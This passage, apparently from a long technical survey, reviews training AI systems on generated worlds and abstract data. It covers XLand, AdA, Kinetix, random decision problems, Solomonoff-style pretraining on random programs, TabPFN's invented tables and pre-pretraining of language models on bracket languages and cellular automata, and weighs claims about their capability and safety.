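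Methods that don't use a language model are also improving. Mead and colleagues give the level designer more frequent feedback and a better estimate of regret, and their method's advantage over older ones grows with the size of the environment. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) reduces the number of interactions the teacher needs with the student. The teacher builds a profile of the student from its results on a set of test levels, and trains partly on synthetic data. But in these methods, as in PAIRED, people still decide which features of a world can vary.

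So far, people have supplied the variety, either as parameters or as text. Some generator may already have done better without anyone noticing. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey, finds established ways to check that a generated environment works correctly but little research on measuring how diverse or complex it is.

### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

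Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must be capable of open-ended invention. By definition, it must perform a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, and people and societies gain new knowledge through open-ended invention, so an AI that surpasses them must be capable of it too. A fixed dataset can't sustain this forever, because an observer who has learned to predict the data will find nothing new in a model of it. They accept that everything a superhuman AI had consumed by the end of its training would, in principle, be a sufficient dataset. But they doubt that anyone could collect it in advance, since people seldom record how an idea developed, including the mistakes. The AI would have to produce the data itself by forming hypotheses and testing them, as scientists do.

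The best reply to this is that an AI could be superhuman without being open-ended for people, as Hughes and colleagues define the term. An AI that proved important theorems by methods no person could follow, however many of its earlier proofs they studied, would clearly be superhuman at mathematics. But its work wouldn't be learnable for any human observer, so for people it wouldn't be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues recognise that a system could become impossible for its observers to follow, and say that nobody should build one. That is a reasonable view about which superhuman AI is desirable, but in taking it they concede that the other kind is possible. They could choose a more intelligent observer, who would still find the proofs learnable, but then people could no longer use the claim to predict what they themselves would see.

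The definition also requires novelty without end. An AI could overtake people at everything and then stop improving, and it would still be superhuman.

A weaker claim still holds, that an AI is unlikely to get far beyond people by studying a fixed record of what they have done, and needs some source of new problems and evidence. This only partly supports training in abstract environments, because the source could just as well be a laboratory or the internet. Hughes and colleagues themselves want to combine open-ended search with foundation models, because a search through all of mathematics without human knowledge to guide it could be wasted on obscure theorems nobody needs.

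## XLand and other generated worlds

POET varied the obstacles on a course and PAIRED varied the walls of a maze, but the goal was always the same. XLand, DeepMind's three-dimensional simulated world, also varies the goals and the other players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes training agents in XLand from random weights, without human demonstrations. Some of the team have since joined Ineffable Intelligence.

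### Worlds, goals and other players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players. A program makes the world by laying tiles and ramps on a rectangular grid and scattering objects over them. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Each player carries a gadget that either freezes an object in place for five seconds or sends an object or player back to its starting point.

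The game gives every player a goal made of simple statements, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere". Each statement uses one of four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) or its negation, and a goal can join statements with "and" and "or". In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. About 200 basic statements are enough for more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

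The agent receives its own goal but not the other players' goals, along with a first-person picture of the world and a signal about the forces on whatever it is holding. A game lasts 900 time steps, or about two minutes, and the agent earns a point for each step at which its goal is true. It does not see its points, so it has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

### Choosing tasks and training generations

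Most random XLand tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. The training program tries each task ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that moves at random. It keeps the task only if the random player does badly and the agent reliably beats that player but seldom scores high. Several agents train side by side with different cut-offs for these tests, and the program sometimes replaces an agent with a slightly altered copy of a better one. Without the filter, the score an agent could reach on nine tasks in ten fell by about 65%.

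The team trained five generations of agents. Each new generation learned partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also joined the pool of opponents.

Instead of using the normal reward, Stooke and colleagues rewarded the first two generations of agents for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. They did this because an agent that can't see its points is discouraged from touching anything, since moving an object might undo a goal it has already met. The agents learned to make something happen in nearly every task but still scored poorly on many of them. Later generations improved on this with the normal reward.

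### What the XLand agent could do

The main test had 11,746 tasks, made by combining 1,678 world-game pairs with seven sets of co-players. None of the tasks appeared in training. The final agent scored in 95% of them. Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible for people too, for example because they required making an opponent pick something up.

To score, though, an agent only has to meet the goal for one step out of 900. A stricter measure divides the agent's score by the best score that a mix of the project's trained agents could achieve. The agent reached at least 82% of that level on nine tasks in ten, and 112% on the median task. Because this measure compares the agent only with others from the same project, it doesn't show how the agent would compare with a person.

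The team also designed 42 tasks by hand, including some that the generator could not have produced. In one, the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, although every training world had ramps where players needed them. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze it in place and walked up. It may have been using the slab as a tool, but Stooke and colleagues accept that it may just throw things when it is stuck. Its failures make luck seem more likely. It could not complete tasks that required several ramps, and it fell into a chasm it was supposed to bridge, a kind of inescapable place that no training world had contained.

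The evidence of skill is better for hide and seek, which never appeared in training. Agents from later in the final generation's training were better at both hiding and seeking than earlier ones. They had practised related goals, such as keeping an opponent in view while the opponent tried to do something else.

The team then gave the agent 100 million steps of further training on each of several hand-made tasks. They measured the results against a ceiling of 900 points, which even a perfect player could not quite reach:

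| Agent | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| New agent, 100 million steps on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent, no training on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent, 100 million further steps on the task | 77% |

The new agents mostly scored zero, so XLand training gave the XLand agent a large head start. That agent at first failed a task that required leading another player to a particular floor, but learned it with the extra training. The extra training took only about 30 minutes of computing per task, but its 100 million steps equal more than 110,000 two-minute games, or about five months of continuous play.

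### AdA and learning within a few attempts

DeepMind's next agent, AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), was an attempt to match the speed at which people learn simple new games, as Bauer, Baumli and colleagues explain in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023).

A later version of XLand added rules about what happens when objects meet, some of them hidden from the agent. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might both vanish when they come close, leaving a purple cube. If the goal is to hold a purple cube and the world contains none, the agent has to find out which objects to combine, and a wrong combination can destroy the ones it needs.

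AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can improve by in-context learning. Unlike the earlier XLand agent, it can see its rewards. During training it had one to six attempts per task, so it could do well by experimenting in the early ones and applying what it had found in the later ones.

With more attempts, AdA improved on more than 80% of 1,000 new generated tasks. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players who had trained in XLand. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the players reported lag in the controls. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object to push another, which is very rare in XLand. AdA solved some that people could not, probably because those tasks required precise control.

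Bauer and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time:

- *Memory.* A simple recurrent network, which squeezes everything it has seen into one running summary, failed to adapt. Adding attention, which lets the network look back at particular past moments, recovered most of the performance of the full design. Lengthening the memory from 600 to 4,200 time steps helped further, especially on the hardest tasks.
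- *Size.* Larger networks did better, and the gap widened with more attempts. But the largest, with 265 million weights in its main component, did worse than one with 23 million unless it began by imitating a smaller trained agent.
- *Choice of tasks.* Selecting tasks at the edge of the agent's ability was much better than drawing them at random. The best method used an estimate of regret.
- *Number of tasks.* Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks beat agents of the same size trained on 200 million. The larger network gained more from the larger pool.

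The effect of the number of tasks matters most for the capability claim, because it suggests that variety itself improves adaptation. Both task pools came from the same generator, however. The larger one had 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of new layouts from that of new rules. The team ran each of these comparisons only once, saying that results varied little between runs.

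### Random machines

XLand agents always have the same body. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) keeps the goal the same and varies the body instead. Its two-dimensional worlds contain only circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, which a program assembles at random into tens of millions of machines and obstacles. The agent controls every motor and thruster, and has to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching anything red.

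The agent receives a list of each part's properties, such as position, speed and friction, rather than an image. The training program discards levels that are solved when the agent does nothing, then picks from the rest using p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Two other selection methods, including a version of the regret-based one that worked best for AdA, did no better than random choice here. A method that chooses tasks well in one generated world may therefore be useless in another.

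After five billion steps, Matthews and colleagues tested the agents zero-shot on 74 human-designed levels, including a walking robot, a catapult and a pinball table. The agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones, but improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. The random generator could in principle have produced any of these levels.

Training on the large levels usually worked better for an agent that had already trained on random machines than for a new one. In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. New agents never managed this in a billion steps, because they lose points for backing away. The agent that had trained on random machines already succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little more training made it reliable. But Car-Ramp was one of only two levels, out of 74, where earlier training made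 the difference between failure and success.

### Random decision problems

A generated world can omit physics altogether. A *Markov decision process* is a list of situations, called states, with a list of actions available in each. For every state and action, it specifies the chance of moving to each possible next state and the reward for doing so.

In an example with three states, pressing button A in state 1 might lead to state 2 with probability 0.8 and give 0.3 points, while button B leads back to state 1 and gives nothing. The next problem has newly drawn numbers, so remembering that button A was good doesn't help. The agent has to learn a method that works across problems, such as trying each button, keeping track of the results and then planning a route to the rewards.

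OmniRL is a model trained on a huge number of problems like this. *ICR-RL* (Schiff, Lindenbaum and Efroni, 2025) describes how OmniRL learned from records of many different players' moves and adapts to a new problem using only its input. The paper notes that OmniRL can handle only separate, countable states. A continuous quantity, such as the angle of a robot's arm, would first need to be divided into steps.

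*Learning In-Context Decision Making with Synthetic MDPs* tests a similar idea with data from eight families of simple random processes, some of them continuous. Agents trained on this data performed about as well as agents trained on data from real environments. If that result holds widely, much of what agents gain from realistic training environments is a general method of learning from rewards, which they can learn just as well from simple random processes.

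Schiff and colleagues themselves went a step further and used a model that had never trained on decisions at all. TabPFN learned to fill in missing values in millions of small artificial tables. To use it for control, they put each past move in a table row, with the state and action as inputs and the value of the move as the number to predict. They calculate that value as

value = r + γ × (highest predicted value among the next actions)

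where r is the immediate reward and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The values begin as rough guesses. TabPFN predicts them, the program puts its predictions back into the formula, and the cycle repeats until rewards late in a game have raised the values of the moves that led to them. The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest predicted value.

The team tested the method on three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, getting an underpowered car up a hill and swinging up a jointed arm. It was competitive with DQN, a widely used reinforcement learning method, and beat two others. But people wrote the formula and the procedure for repeating it, so TabPFN supplied only the predictions. The method also tended to do badly when rewards were rare, and the team added more frequent rewards to each task.

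### How far the skills carried

Kinetix tested its agents on new levels with very different machines, but the goal, the physics and the form of the input stayed the same. XLand and AdA went further by giving their agents new goals and, in AdA's case, new hidden rules about objects, but these were still new games within one engine. Even the tasks used for further training were XLand tasks, and the well-known robot exercises in Kinetix were rebuilt in its own engine.

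None of these three experiments shows transfer to a task outside the simulator, and testing for it would be difficult. AdA takes an XLand picture and an XLand goal as input and can only move an XLand body, so it cannot receive a chess position or a question about algebra. A language model can attempt any task that someone can describe in text, which makes broad transfer much easier to test.

The random decision problems and artificial tables are more portable because they have no engine. TabPFN could work on the pole-and-cart problem because it can handle any problem that fits in a table. But it carried over only a general way of learning from examples. Nothing in its training could have taught it a specific skill, such as finding a way around a wall. Designers of abstract environments may have to choose between teaching rich skills tied to one kind of world and teaching widely applicable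 skills that leave most of the learning still to be done.

### What the designers built in

XLand contains no human play, but its designers built in a good deal of what people know about the physical world. They used Unity, a video-game engine, so objects are solid, fall when dropped and roll down slopes. People also chose the possible goals, which use relations that matter to creatures with bodies and eyes, such as being near, on top of, in sight of or in possession of something.

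Some of this knowledge is built into the network. Stooke and colleagues designed part of it to estimate the value of each alternative in a goal separately and attend to the most promising one. Replacing this part with a simpler design lowered performance by about 30%. AdA's quick learning also depends on what stays the same from task to task, because a player who already understands space, movement and falling objects only has to discover the new rules.

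XLand is a poor example of the knowledge isolation that the safety claim relies on. Its agents learn nothing about language, computers or people, but they practise chasing opponents, taking things from them and staying out of their sight, which would be useful skills in the real world. Kinetix agents learn about gravity and friction but train without other players. A system trained on random decision problems would learn about neither physics nor other players.

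### Does more variety produce more general agents?

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that the kind of variety matters more than the number of tasks. They distinguish adding tasks under fixed rules from adding environments with different rules, and they expect only different rules to teach agents to adapt to unfamiliar worlds. The systems in this section vary different things:

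| System | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| XLand | Layouts, goals, other players | Body, controls, physics |
| AdA | The same, plus rules for combining objects | Body, controls, basic physics |
| Kinetix | Bodies, motors, obstacles | Goal, laws of physics |
| OmniRL | The effects and rewards of actions | Separate, countable states |

By this standard, most of XLand's 10³⁷ games give the agent a new task under the same rules, whereas AdA's hidden rules change how the world responds to the agent.

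Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to measure how different two environments are. The same player acts for a fixed number of steps in each, and they compare the probabilities of everything it might observe. The distance is the largest difference that any allowed player could produce. Two programs with different code that always respond identically have a distance of zero. This helps avoid counting duplicates, but two kinds of television noise could also be far apart.

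Their paper is a position paper, so the evidence has to come from other work, and recent results are mixed. *Vintix* (2025) trains a model on records of actions and rewards from several domains instead of on text. For each of two collections of robot tasks, it shows one new task that the model solved and one that it failed, which is too few to give a success rate. *Vintix II* reports that an earlier method remained limited on unseen tasks even after researchers had extended it to many domains, and proposes a different training method to address this.

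*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) starts from a language model and uses much the same setup as AdA. The model plays several episodes in an environment whose rules stay the same, keeps the whole transcript in its input, and must improve without changes to its weights.

SPADE, the system in which a language model writes games for itself, did better with games that adapted to the model than with a fixed set. But the adaptive games differed from the fixed set in both how varied they were and how well they matched the model's ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

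AdA's agents started from random weights, so their gains from a larger task pool can't have come from human text, but the team tested them only in XLand. A more decisive experiment would keep the number of tasks fixed, vary the number of different rule sets, and test agents trained from random weights in an engine that none of them had trained in.

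## Models trained only on random programs and invented tables

Some researchers have trained models on the output of random programs, hoping to find a prediction method that works on any data. A well-known theorem seems to rule out such a method.

### Why no learner is best at everything

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, concerns a learner that sees an unknown function's outputs for some inputs and has to predict the rest. Suppose there are finitely many inputs, and each has one of *k* possible outputs. Averaged over all possible functions, weighted equally, every learner gets exactly 1/*k* of the unseen outputs right, whether it uses a sophisticated statistical method or always guesses the same output.

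For example, take sequences of six bits. A learner has seen 0101 and must predict the last two bits. One learner continues the pattern and predicts 01, while another deliberately breaks it and predicts 10. There are four possible endings:

| True ending | Correct bits, continuing the pattern | Correct bits, breaking the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |
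| Total | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Any other rule also scores 4 of 8, because each hidden bit is 0 in half of the endings and 1 in the other half, whatever came before. So if training makes a model better at some tasks, it must make it worse at others. But this conclusion depends on weighting all four endings equally, and nobody who has seen 0101 thinks they are equally likely.

### Solomonoff's prior

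A *prior* is what a learner expects before it sees the data of a task. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that favours whatever short programs can produce. Each program *p* gets a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, ℓ(*p*), and the prior probability of a sequence *x* is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

This is also the chance of getting *x* by tossing a coin to choose every bit of a program and then running it.

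To see the effect, take a toy language with two instructions, each four bits long. REPEAT is followed by two bits and prints them over and over. PRINT is followed by six bits and prints them once. Five programs have an output that begins with 0101:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPEAT 01 | 6 bits | 16/1024 | 01 |
| PRINT 010100 | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 00 |
| PRINT 010101 | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 01 |
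| PRINT 010110 | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 10 |
| PRINT 010111 | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 11 |

The weights add up to 20/1024, and programs that continue with 01 account for 17/1024, so the probability of 01 is 85%. The learner that continues the pattern now gets 1.8 of the two bits right on average, and the one that breaks it gets only 0.2. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies because the endings don't have equal weight.

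In a full programming language, this preference limits how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose a program *N* bits long generates an endless sequence, and the learner always predicts whichever next bit has more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1, and the true program's share of 2^(−N) is never eliminated, so the learner makes at most about *N* mistakes, however long the sequence runs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that simulates a fluid. The learner would predict the simulation perfectly after fewer than *N* errors.

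### What the real world must be like

This guarantee applies to real data only if a computer can simulate whatever produces the data, using random numbers if necessary. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) considers this a very broad assumption that probably covers any data people could hope to analyse by computer.

That alone doesn't make the guarantee useful. If the shortest program for some data is a trillion bits long, the learner could make a trillion mistakes before it predicted the data correctly. The data must also have a program that is short compared with the amount of data available, and few sequences have one. Among all sequences of 100 bits, fewer than one in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. If all sequences were equally likely in nature, a preference for short programs would almost never help. Science often explains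 a great many observations with a few equations, which is a good reason to think that they aren't equally likely.

The choice of programming language matters too. Somebody could design a language in which "alternate four times, then stop alternating" is a very short program, and a learner using it would expect the alternation to stop after 0101. Translating programs from one language to another adds only a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language has little effect once there is enough data, but it could determine the prediction when there are only a few dozen observations.

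Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly because, as Turing proved, no procedure can identify every program that runs forever without printing anything. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) summarises Sterkenburg's argument that no computable approximation can have any of the prior's optimality properties. Bloem responds by using a smaller class of programs, such as those that finish within a time limit. In the long run, a weighted mixture of all the programs in the class predicts almost as well as the best of them, but this weaker guarantee covers only data that some program in the class could have produced. A neural network trained on samples from the mixture only approximates it, so experiments are needed to test whether the idea works in practice.

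### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated training data with BrainPhoque, a programming language with seven instructions. They drew programs at random, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Several kinds of neural network then learned to predict each symbol from the ones before it. Every sequence came from a different program, so the networks had to learn in context.

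The team first checked that networks can learn the ideal strategy at all. They used simpler data, in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits and the best possible predictor is known. The largest transformers (the type of network behind most language models) matched that predictor.

The BrainPhoque data has no computable ideal to compare the networks with, so the team calculated a loose benchmark from the length of the program that generated each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. All the networks beat this benchmark without ever seeing the programs, and larger networks did better.

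The results on other tasks were weaker. The team tested the networks, without further training, on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and the transformers' accuracy rose only a little. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, transformers did badly even on the kinds of data they had trained on. The team did not test any real-world data.

One difficulty is that most random programs are uninteresting. A program could in principle draw a cow or play chess, but the chance of sampling one that does is minute. The team therefore changed the probability of sampling each instruction, which produced 137 times as many programs they considered interesting. They proved that such changes preserve universality as long as every program keeps some chance of being sampled. Still, the improvement came from human judgement about which programs are worth running.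 They also acknowledge that human text has an advantage over their data, because people wrote it while doing the kinds of tasks people care about.

### Random networks and real text

Bloem's programs are small neural networks with random weights. A random string of characters contains nothing to learn, but after it passes through such a network, some characters and combinations recur. Bloem put the results back into a pool and passed them through more random networks, which built up more complicated structure. He then trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long, and tested it on real data.

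He tested the transformer zero-shot on Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, and compared it with a Markov model, which counts what followed the last few characters earlier in the same passage. The transformer did substantially better, and larger transformers did better still.

This is transfer from data with no human content to human writing. But the Markov model is a weak baseline, since it has no information about words and bases each prediction on at most the five preceding characters. The transformer also failed to beat it on most of the artificial tests, some of which have very simple solutions. In one, six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse, as in 011010 and then 010110. Bloem points out that a truly universal predictor would soon learn this pattern.

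Bloem then trained the model on Wikipedia and on the code of the Linux operating system. It reached about the same final performance as a model trained from scratch, with roughly a million fewer examples. Saving those million examples required 20 million artificial ones, so the method saves effort only if people reuse the same starting model for many tasks. The model also kept most of its ability on data it was not currently training on, which a model specialised from the start might lack.

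### How TabPFN's tables are made

TabPFN achieves far better results on real data by attempting much less. It predicts a missing column in a table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it entirely on invented tables. Their generator builds each one in six steps:

1. It draws the size of the table and the difficulty of the problem.
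2. It draws a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from A to B means that A influences B.
3. It gives each arrow a random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions), and adds some noise.
4. For each row, it feeds random numbers in at the points with no incoming arrows and calculates all the others.
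5. It picks some points as the visible columns and one as the target to predict.
6. It makes the table messier, for example by distorting a column, rounding numbers into groups or deleting values.

Here is a simple example. Suppose A is a random number, B is A² plus a little noise, and C is 1 if B is above 2 and 0 otherwise. D has no connection to the rest. The generator hides B and makes C the target:

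| A | D | C |
|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 1.8 | −0.4 | 1 |
| −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | ? |

To fill in the last cell correctly, with a 1, a learner has to notice that D is useless and that C is 1 when A is far from zero in either direction.

### How TabPFN learns and how people use it

During training, a transformer reads the whole table at once. In each layer, every cell first draws on the other cells in its row, then on the cells in its column. The rows with missing targets can draw on the complete rows but not on each other. The transformer gives a probability for each possible answer, and its penalty is

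−log(probability it gave to the right answer)

The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next table, which has different columns and causes. The weights therefore store a method of learning from tables. Training each model on about 130 million tables took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards.

Minimising this penalty moves the model towards the best predictions possible for a learner that uses the generator as its prior. TabPFN therefore works on the same principle as Solomonoff's method, but its prior covers only the causal graphs that the generator is likely to draw, a much narrower set than all possible programs.

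A hospital could use TabPFN on a real table with a row for each past patient, including the outcome, and a row for each new patient, with the outcome left blank. TabPFN predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, by in-context learning. By default, it does this several times with the data prepared slightly differently, such as with the columns reordered, and averages the predictions.

### Results on real tables

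Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In 29 of them the task was to predict a category, and in 28 a number. The strongest rival was usually CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and trains from scratch on every table. On each dataset, the best method scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

| Task | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
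| Categories, tuned settings | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Numbers, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Numbers, tuned settings | 0.968 | 0.875 |

On tasks that involved predicting categories, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average with default settings and beat rivals tuned for four hours. It also matched CatBoost's default accuracy with half as many training rows. The scoring scale exaggerates small differences, because the worst method gets 0 even if it is only slightly behind, and CatBoost still won on some datasets. But the tests used real problems from many fields, and TabPFN had never trained on a real table. No other system in this comparison of abstract environments has so far transferred as well to practical work.

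The newest version of TabPFN handles up to a million rows, according to Prior Labs' September 2026 technical report, *TabPFN-3.5*. Members of the TabPFN-3.5 family rank first on all seven benchmarks in the report, including first of 89 methods on TabArena, a widely used collection of 51 datasets. Google's TabFM, one of the nearest rivals on TabArena, was trained on hundreds of millions of tables that also came from causal models, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

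Tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still did best on three kinds of problem in BeyondArena, a benchmark with less tidy data: very large tables, predictions about a later period, and groups missing from the training rows, such as the patients of a new hospital. TabPFN-3.5 matched them on the last two when the tables had no more than 100,000 rows.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares models on two large collections of hospital records, MIMIC and eICU, among other datasets. The previous version, TabPFN-3, scored 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.759 on eICU, while XGBoost, another tree-based method, scored 0.819 and 0.792. TabPFN-3 was ahead on small datasets about diabetes and heart disease, but by less than the margin of error.

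### What the designers knew about real tables

Hollmann and colleagues trained the original model without real tables, but they used a good deal of knowledge about real tables to set up the generator. They chose its settings to cover situations they expected to meet in practice. They tried out settings at random, trained a model with each, and kept those that worked best on separate development datasets, none of which appeared in the final tests.

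This kind of selection conveys very little information. Choosing the best of 1,000 settings, for instance, conveys at most about ten bits about the development datasets, because ten yes-or-no answers can identify one option in 1,000. The designers' ideas about what to put in the generator convey much more, and these have accumulated. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists eight changes to the generator. One adds spatial relationships, because many real tables contain longitude and latitude. Another adds change over time, and a third corrects the previous version's trouble with rapidly oscillating data. For TabPFN-3.5, the company adjusted the generator again to produce more realistic tables with many columns, many categories or separate groups, the kinds of table on which earlier models had fallen behind.

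So each version's weaknesses on real data guide the design of the next generator. The no-free-lunch theorem suggests why this is necessary. TabPFN can beat other methods only on tables that resemble its invented ones, so people have to find out what real tables are like to make the two match. The generator also determines how confident the model is. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's uncertainty estimates are tightly linked to the designed prior. If real data contain patterns that the generator never produces, the model could be confidently wrong.

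TabPFN's success therefore supports the capability claim for carefully designed abstract data, but it is much weaker evidence that training on random computation in general would work. Bloem's and Grau-Moya's data are closer to the universal ideal, and their models transferred far less.

The safety claim is stronger here than it was for XLand, whose agents practised chasing and hiding from each other. The invented tables have the gaps, categories and trends of real data, but contain nothing about people, language or computers. But TabPFN does not plan or pursue goals, so it would not be dangerous in the relevant way even if it knew more.

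### Does real data help?

In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) further trained the model from the 2025 study on 71 real tables from two public collections. To keep test data out of training, they searched for duplicate rows and columns and used only tables with more than 10,000 rows, since every test table was smaller. The average score on the 29 category datasets rose from 0.954 to 0.976.

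Training on about 97,000 tables from web pages made the model worse, while training on 658 somewhat larger tables from the code-sharing site GitHub helped a little. Garg and colleagues think the web tables, with only about 100 rows each, were too small to be useful.

Table size may also explain some of the benefit of the 71 good tables. The original model had trained on tables with up to 2,048 rows, while the extra training used tables with up to 20,000. The gain grew as Garg and colleagues allowed more rows. To isolate the effect of size, they would need to give another copy of the model the same extra training on large invented tables.

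Later results confirm that real data can help, but that other improvements can matter more. On TALENT, a benchmark of about 300 datasets, extra training on real tables improved the average rank of TabPFN-2.5 from 5.45 to 5.11, according to *TabICLv2* (2026). TabICLv2, a rival model, reached 4.66. TabPFN-3, trained only on invented tables, then beat the real-data version of TabPFN-2.5 by 72 Elo points on TabArena, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons. TabPFN-3 also had a new network design, so its lead isn't due only to its better table generator.

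### From tables to other problems

TabPFN also works on some problems that don't begin as tables. Prior Labs found that the general TabPFN-3.5 model, with no extra training on time series, forecast them better than a version of TabPFN-3 specialised for time-series forecasting.

Schiff and colleagues gave TabPFN a harder test by using it for reinforcement learning, which breaks the assumptions behind its training data. They describe each row in the invented tables it was trained on as an independent draw from one fixed relationship. When an agent is balancing a pole, however, each row depends on the one before. The values to predict are also partly TabPFN's own earlier predictions, including their errors, and the data change as the agent improves. TabPFN still performed adequately within 250 attempts at each task.

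People helped TabPFN by setting rules for which data it was given. The program added an attempt to the table only if its total reward was higher than that of 95% of earlier attempts. Once the table was full, removing moves that were nearly identical to others was the best way to make room. With this kind of selection, 512 rows worked about as well as 8,096.

The weakness with rare rewards seems to come more from TabPFN than from the approach. When Schiff and colleagues replaced TabPFN with TabICL, a similar model with a different generator and network design, and kept all other settings the same, the method learned the pole task much better from rare rewards. However, all three of their control problems describe the situation with just a few numbers. The method has not yet been tested on camera images or a complicated robot, and it slows down as the table grows because computing time rises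 with the square of the number of rows.

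## Language models started on formal languages and cellular automata

While TabPFN only has to fill in a table, a language model has to learn words, so researchers have used abstract data as a short first stage before the main training on text. Developers already call the main training "pretraining", so the earlier stage is called *pre-pretraining*.

The hypothesis behind this approach is that a language model learns two separable things from text. To finish "The capital of France is", it needs a fact. To finish "Anna lent Ben her key, and a week later Ben gave it back to", it has to keep track of who had the key, but it needs no facts about Anna or Ben. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model could learn this kind of skill first, from data that contain no facts, much as infants stack blocks long before they can reason in sophisticated ways. *Rethinking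 Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) points out that in people, too, reasoning is largely separate from skill with language.

Experiments on this have three steps:

1. A program generates sequences of symbols, or *tokens*. A model with random weights learns to predict each token from the ones before it.
2. The experimenters keep most of the weights. They usually replace the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for individual tokens, because the model is about to switch to a different vocabulary.
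3. They train the model on text, and compare it with a model that started from random weights and read the same text.

If the first model ends up better at predicting text, it gained something from data without facts. It may have learned a skill, such as keeping track of earlier tokens, or the first stage may only have left its weights in a state that makes later training go more smoothly. Much of the dispute is about which of these happened.

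### What brackets and automata could teach

In a *bracket language*, every opening bracket must eventually close. In a properly nested string, such as `([()][])`, the most recently opened bracket closes first. A "shuffled" version drops this rule, so `([(]))` is also valid.

Suppose a model has read `([(` and has to predict the next token. It could always be another opening bracket. A closing bracket must be `)` in the nested language, but could be `)` or `]` in the shuffled one. The experiments use up to 128 kinds of bracket, and a bracket can stay open for many tokens, so the model has to look far back to work out which brackets can close. Ordinary language has similar dependencies, since a singular subject needs a singular verb however many words come between them.

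A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. Here is one update of a small one. A cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the four cells next to it is 1, and otherwise becomes 0:

```
before        after
0 0 0         0 1 0
0 1 0         1 0 1
0 0 0         0 1 0
```

These two grids aren't enough to determine the rule, because "at least one" would have given the same result. The next grid distinguishes the two rules. The cell in the middle of the cross now has four neighbours at 1, so it stays 0 under the original rule but would become 1 under "at least one". To predict such a sequence, a model has to guess the rule, apply it to every cell, and revise it when a cell comes out wrong.

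### Brackets, sorting and other simple procedures

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu and colleagues trained language models on bracket languages before training them on text. A model with a billion weights then needed 33% less text to reach the same performance as one trained only on text. They attributed this to the model having learned to expect hierarchical structure, which natural language also has.

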